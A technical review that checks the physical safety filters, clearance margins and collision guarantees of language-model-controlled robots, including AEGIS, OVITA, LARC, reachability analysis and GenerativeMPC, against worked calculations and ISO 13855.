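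minimise ‖u − u_original‖², subject to ḣ ≥ −αh.

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a constant that sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. More generally, α can be a function of h. If the original command already satisfies the condition, the filter does not change it.

Suppose h is simply the distance d between the gripper and a bottle, and α is 10 per second, the value Hu and colleagues use. The gripper may then approach at no more than 10 × d per second. A gripper moving at 200 mm/s feels no effect until it is 20 mm away. From there the filter slows it steadily, and the gap shrinks as

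d = 20 × e^(−10t) mm.

After half a second, 0.13 mm is left. The gap never reaches zero, so the filter's guarantee holds, but on almost any robot arm this is a zero-margin path. The guarantee also assumes that the arm responds at once. An arm moving at the limit that reacts 0.1 seconds late travels 10 × d × 0.1 = d in that time, which is exactly the remaining gap, whatever its size.

Keeping a margin δ requires defining h as d − δ. The table compares the two definitions for δ = 20 mm.

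| Distance to the bottle | Fastest approach, h = d | Fastest approach, h = d − 20 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 1,000 mm/s | 800 mm/s |
| 40 mm | 400 mm/s | 200 mm/s |
| 20 mm | 200 mm/s | 0 |
| 10 mm | 100 mm/s | Must back away at 100 mm/s or more |

With the margin, the gripper stops 20 mm away, and if an error carries it closer, the filter pushes it back out. As with a CNC checker, δ must be at least as large as the error bound, which here includes the distance the arm travels before it responds.

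The margin also has to enter the formula correctly. Maurya, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *OVITA*, describe a system in which a language model writes code that edits a robot's waypoints, and an optimiser then moves the waypoints as little as possible to satisfy a set of limits. For an obstacle enclosed in a sphere of radius R, the published limit is

(distance from the sphere's centre)² ≥ R² + δ².

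With R = 100 mm and δ = 10 mm, the waypoint has to be √(10,000 + 100) = 100.5 mm from the centre, which is only 0.5 mm from the sphere. To get 10 mm of clearance from the published formula, a user would have to enter a δ of about 46 mm. The right-hand side should be (R + δ)², which gives a distance of 110 mm from the centre.

### A filter on a vision-language-action model

Hu and colleagues built a filter of this kind, called AEGIS, for vision-language-action models, which have no written path to check. A vision-language model identifies the object in the scene most likely to be in the way. Other software finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid around the points, places another around the robot's hand, and uses the distance between the two as h. The calculation takes about a third of a millisecond, so it can run on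 every command.

In SafeLIBERO, the model π0.5 left the obstacle undisturbed in 17.1 per cent of runs without the filter and 68.9 per cent with it. Its task success also rose, from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent. Hu and colleagues explain that without the filter, the arm often knocked the obstacle over and then couldn't reach its target.

Nearly a third of the runs with AEGIS ended in a collision, even though it comes with a proof that the hand will not hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the vision-language model has named the right object and that the two ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the hand, but neither assumption always holds. To remove stray measurements, the software discards the fifth of the points farthest from the object's centre, which could include points on a mug's handle. Hu and colleagues blame most of the collisions on errors of this sort. The filter also protects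 only the hand, so the forearm can still hit something.

AEGIS sets no margin, since h is just the distance between the ellipsoids. The ellipsoids are larger than the things inside them, which leaves some spare room, but the amount varies and is zero where the hand touches the inside of its ellipsoid.

A filter can stop a bad movement without finding a better one. Suppose the hand is 5 mm from the flat side of a box, where the filter limits its speed towards the box to 50 mm/s. If the model commands 150 mm/s towards the box and 80 mm/s sideways, the filter reduces the first speed to 50 mm/s and keeps the second, so the hand slides along the box. If the model commands 150 mm/s straight at the box, the closest safe command is 50 mm/s in the same direction, so the hand approaches ever more slowly and never goes round the box.

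Xu and colleagues make this objection to AEGIS, but the results only partly support it. The model sends a new command after every new image, so it often finds its own way past the obstacle. The filter raised task success in three of the four groups of tasks, but in the group of longer tasks, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues noticed a related problem. In avoiding an obstacle, the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training, such as unusually high above the table, where the model may behave erratically.

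SafeHarness scored much higher than AEGIS, but the comparison isn't even. Xu and colleagues allowed SafeHarness 900 steps per run, and its successful runs took about 400 on average. Hu and colleagues stopped AEGIS at 300 steps on most tasks and at 550 on the longer ones. AEGIS did better, at 77.9 per cent, in a version where the hand could move but not turn.

Another approach applies the safety condition while the model is still generating its actions. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports that this method left the obstacle undisturbed in an average of 84.0 per cent of runs across the eight SafeLIBERO scenarios that involve picking out an object, compared with 74.8 per cent for AEGIS. However, it did better than AEGIS in four scenarios and worse in four, and it took about 50 per cent more steps.

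### Checking everywhere the robot could be

A robot's position becomes less certain the further ahead it is predicted, but a margin allows for the same error all along the path. If the position is known to within 10 mm now and each step can add an error of up to 5 mm, the uncertainty is 25 mm after three steps and 60 mm after ten. A reachability check calculates the region the robot could occupy at each step, called the reachable set, and tests that region against the obstacles. In effect, it applies a margin that grows along the path.

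Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, applied reachability analysis to a small wheeled robot that GPT-4o steered by writing speeds and turning rates, three steps at a time. They estimated the robot's errors from 600 steps of driving in an empty space, so they needed no detailed model of its mechanics. If a reachable set touches an obstacle, the software adjusts the commands gradually until it no longer does. If that fails, the robot uses the last plan that passed.

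The guarantee holds because every approved plan must end with the robot stopped in a safe place. The robot starts safe, and at each step it either receives a new approved plan or continues with the old one, so it always has a safe way to stop, whatever the language model writes. This mattered in practice because the prompt gave GPT-4o a minimum speed of 0.1 m/s, to discourage it from answering zero. The safety software could still stop the robot, although the prompt didn't allow GPT-4o to do so.

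Hafez and colleagues list a minimum distance to obstacles of 0.1 m for their method and 0.5 m for an alternative filter that looks only one step ahead. The robot still collided in some cases with the alternative filter, but in none of the simulated tests with their method. A robot with a good estimate of its own error can safely work closer to things, so low clearance alone doesn't mean a path is bad. Their method's guarantee holds only if the obstacles stay still, the sensors detect all of them and the errors stay within the range seen in the recorded driving.

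### Small clearance and small surplus

A robot arm needs a check of every link, at every moment between waypoints. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LARC*, do this for arm movements that a planner has already produced. Their method takes an interval of time and places a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends) around each link at the interval's midpoint. It then enlarges the capsule by the farthest the link could move in half the interval:

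b = (half the interval) × (sum over the joints of top speed × reach).

For example, if an interval lasts 0.2 seconds and only one joint moves, at up to 0.5 radians per second, the capsule around a link that reaches 600 mm from that joint grows by 0.1 × 0.5 × 600 = 30 mm. The interval passes if every enlarged capsule stays more than 10 mm from the obstacles. Otherwise, LARC cuts the interval in half, which also halves the enlargement in this example, and tests each half. It abandons an interval that still fails after nine rounds of halving.

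In one movement, an arm reaching into a shelf, the tightest interval had a gap of 10.096 mm, which passed the 10 mm requirement by 0.096 mm. This is very different from the cutter that cleared a clamp by 0.1 mm, because the arm's 0.096 mm was in addition to the required 10 mm gap.

| | Cutter beside the clamp | Arm beside the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 0.1 mm | At least 10.096 mm |
| Required margin | None | 10 mm |
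| Surplus over the requirement | 0.1 mm | 0.096 mm |
| Error that could cause contact | Just over 0.1 mm | More than 10 mm |

Clearance only slightly above the required minimum is harmless if that minimum already covers the error. Planners that look for short paths tend to leave little extra clearance, so a path that barely passes a check is a reason to examine the size of the margin the check requires.

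LARC doesn't show that a 10 mm margin is large enough. Feng and colleagues leave tracking error, the difference between the planned and actual movement, to future work, so the margin has to cover it. In the earlier examples, a 0.1° error in a shoulder joint moved the hand by 1.4 mm, and a half-degree error in a camera moved an obstacle by 7 mm. These add up to 8.4 mm, which leaves 1.6 mm of the margin for everything else.

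Feng and colleagues tested LARC on 160 simulated movements. A separate collision checker, which sampled each movement 250 times a second, found collisions in 21 of them, and LARC approved none of those. It approved 112 of the other 139 and rejected 27. Testing each whole movement at the finest resolution gave the same decisions but took about ten times as long.

The paper calls the 27 rejections conservative because the other checker found no collision in them. But that checker tested only for contact, so some of the rejections may have been correct. For example, it would pass a movement that missed a shelf by 3 mm, which LARC should reject. The other rejections may have happened because the capsules are thicker than the real links.

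Of the 27 rejected movements, 22 came from a standard planner that searches for a collision-free path, with no language model involved. The planner made 60 movements in scenes with obstacles, so LARC rejected more than a third of them. If many of these movements really did pass within 10 mm, any planner that checks only for contact will commonly leave narrow clearances, and language models may not be unusual in this respect.

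### Keeping clear of people

Unlike a clamp, a person can walk towards the robot while it is stopping. The clearance therefore has to cover the distances that the person and the robot travel before the robot stops, plus the error in measuring the person's position.

*GenerativeMPC* works this out for its two-armed mobile robot. The robot moves at 0.10 m/s near people, takes 0.16 seconds to react and brakes at 0.5 m/s². The person walks at 1.6 m/s. The required clearance is the sum of four distances:

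- the person's movement while the robot reacts, 1.6 × 0.16 = 0.256 m
- the robot's own movement in that time, 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.016 m
- the robot's braking distance, 0.10² / (2 × 0.5) = 0.010 m
- an allowance of 0.100 m for sensing error.

The total is 0.382 m. For a person standing still, the first term is zero and the total drops to 0.126 m. A vision-language model helps choose between these settings, but the software doesn't let it go below the calculated minimum.

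The calculation leaves out the distance the person walks while the robot brakes. Braking takes 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.2 seconds, so this adds 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 m, almost as much as the original clearance.

*GenerativeMPC* cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, an international standard on how far protective devices must be from a hazard. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) replaces that edition and adds a calculation for mobile machines that a person might approach from any direction. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula as

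S = K × T + D_DS + S_M + Z.

K is the person's speed, 1,600 mm/s for walking. T is the total time until the machine stops, including braking. S_M is the distance the machine moves, Z allows for effects such as measurement error, and D_DS allows for how far someone can reach past the protective device.

With *GenerativeMPC*'s figures, T is 0.16 + 0.2 = 0.36 seconds. If the robot doesn't speed up while it reacts, S_M is 100 × 0.36 − (500 / 2) × 0.2² = 26 mm. This equals the sum of the paper's two terms for the robot, so only the person's share changes.

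| | *GenerativeMPC* | ISO 13855:2024 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 0.256 m | 0.576 m |
| Robot's movement | 0.026 m | 0.026 m |
| Sensing error | 0.100 m | 0.100 m |
| **Total** | **0.382 m** | **0.702 m** |

The second total is a minimum, because it includes nothing for D_DS or for the tolerance that the standard adds to T. The robot's published clearance is therefore at least 0.32 m too short by the current formula. Most of the total is the distance the person walks, so stopping the robot sooner shortens it. At half the speed, the robot would brake in 0.1 seconds instead of 0.2, and the total would fall to about 0.53 m. Cutting the reaction time by 0.1 seconds would shorten the total by about as much.

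*GenerativeMPC* also cites ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, reports that the specification's content is now part of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations. That content includes speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops as a person comes closer. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current edition, has separate clauses on minimum distances and on designing shared workspaces. These editions are the right starting point for setting a clearance today.

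The clearance in *GenerativeMPC* is also a soft limit. The planner adds a penalty when the centre of the robot comes closer to a person than a set radius, which is 1.03 m for someone walking, and weighs this penalty against other goals. With the published weights, being 13 cm inside that radius at any one step adds about the same penalty as being 1 cm out of position. On the real robot, the closest approach to a person standing still averaged 0.855 m from the robot's centre over five runs, or about 0.2 m from its front, which was enough for the stationary setting. The paper reports only one trial with a walking person and doesn't give the distance.

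The 0.16-second reaction time doesn't include the vision-language model, which takes about 3.5 seconds to identify what the robot has detected. The robot queries the model when something comes within 1.5 m, and a walking person covers 5.6 m before the answer arrives. The larger clearance would have to apply as soon as the laser scanner detects anything, and the model could then reduce it. *GenerativeMPC* uses its cautious settings for objects the model can't identify, but doesn't specify which settings apply while the robot waits for the answer.
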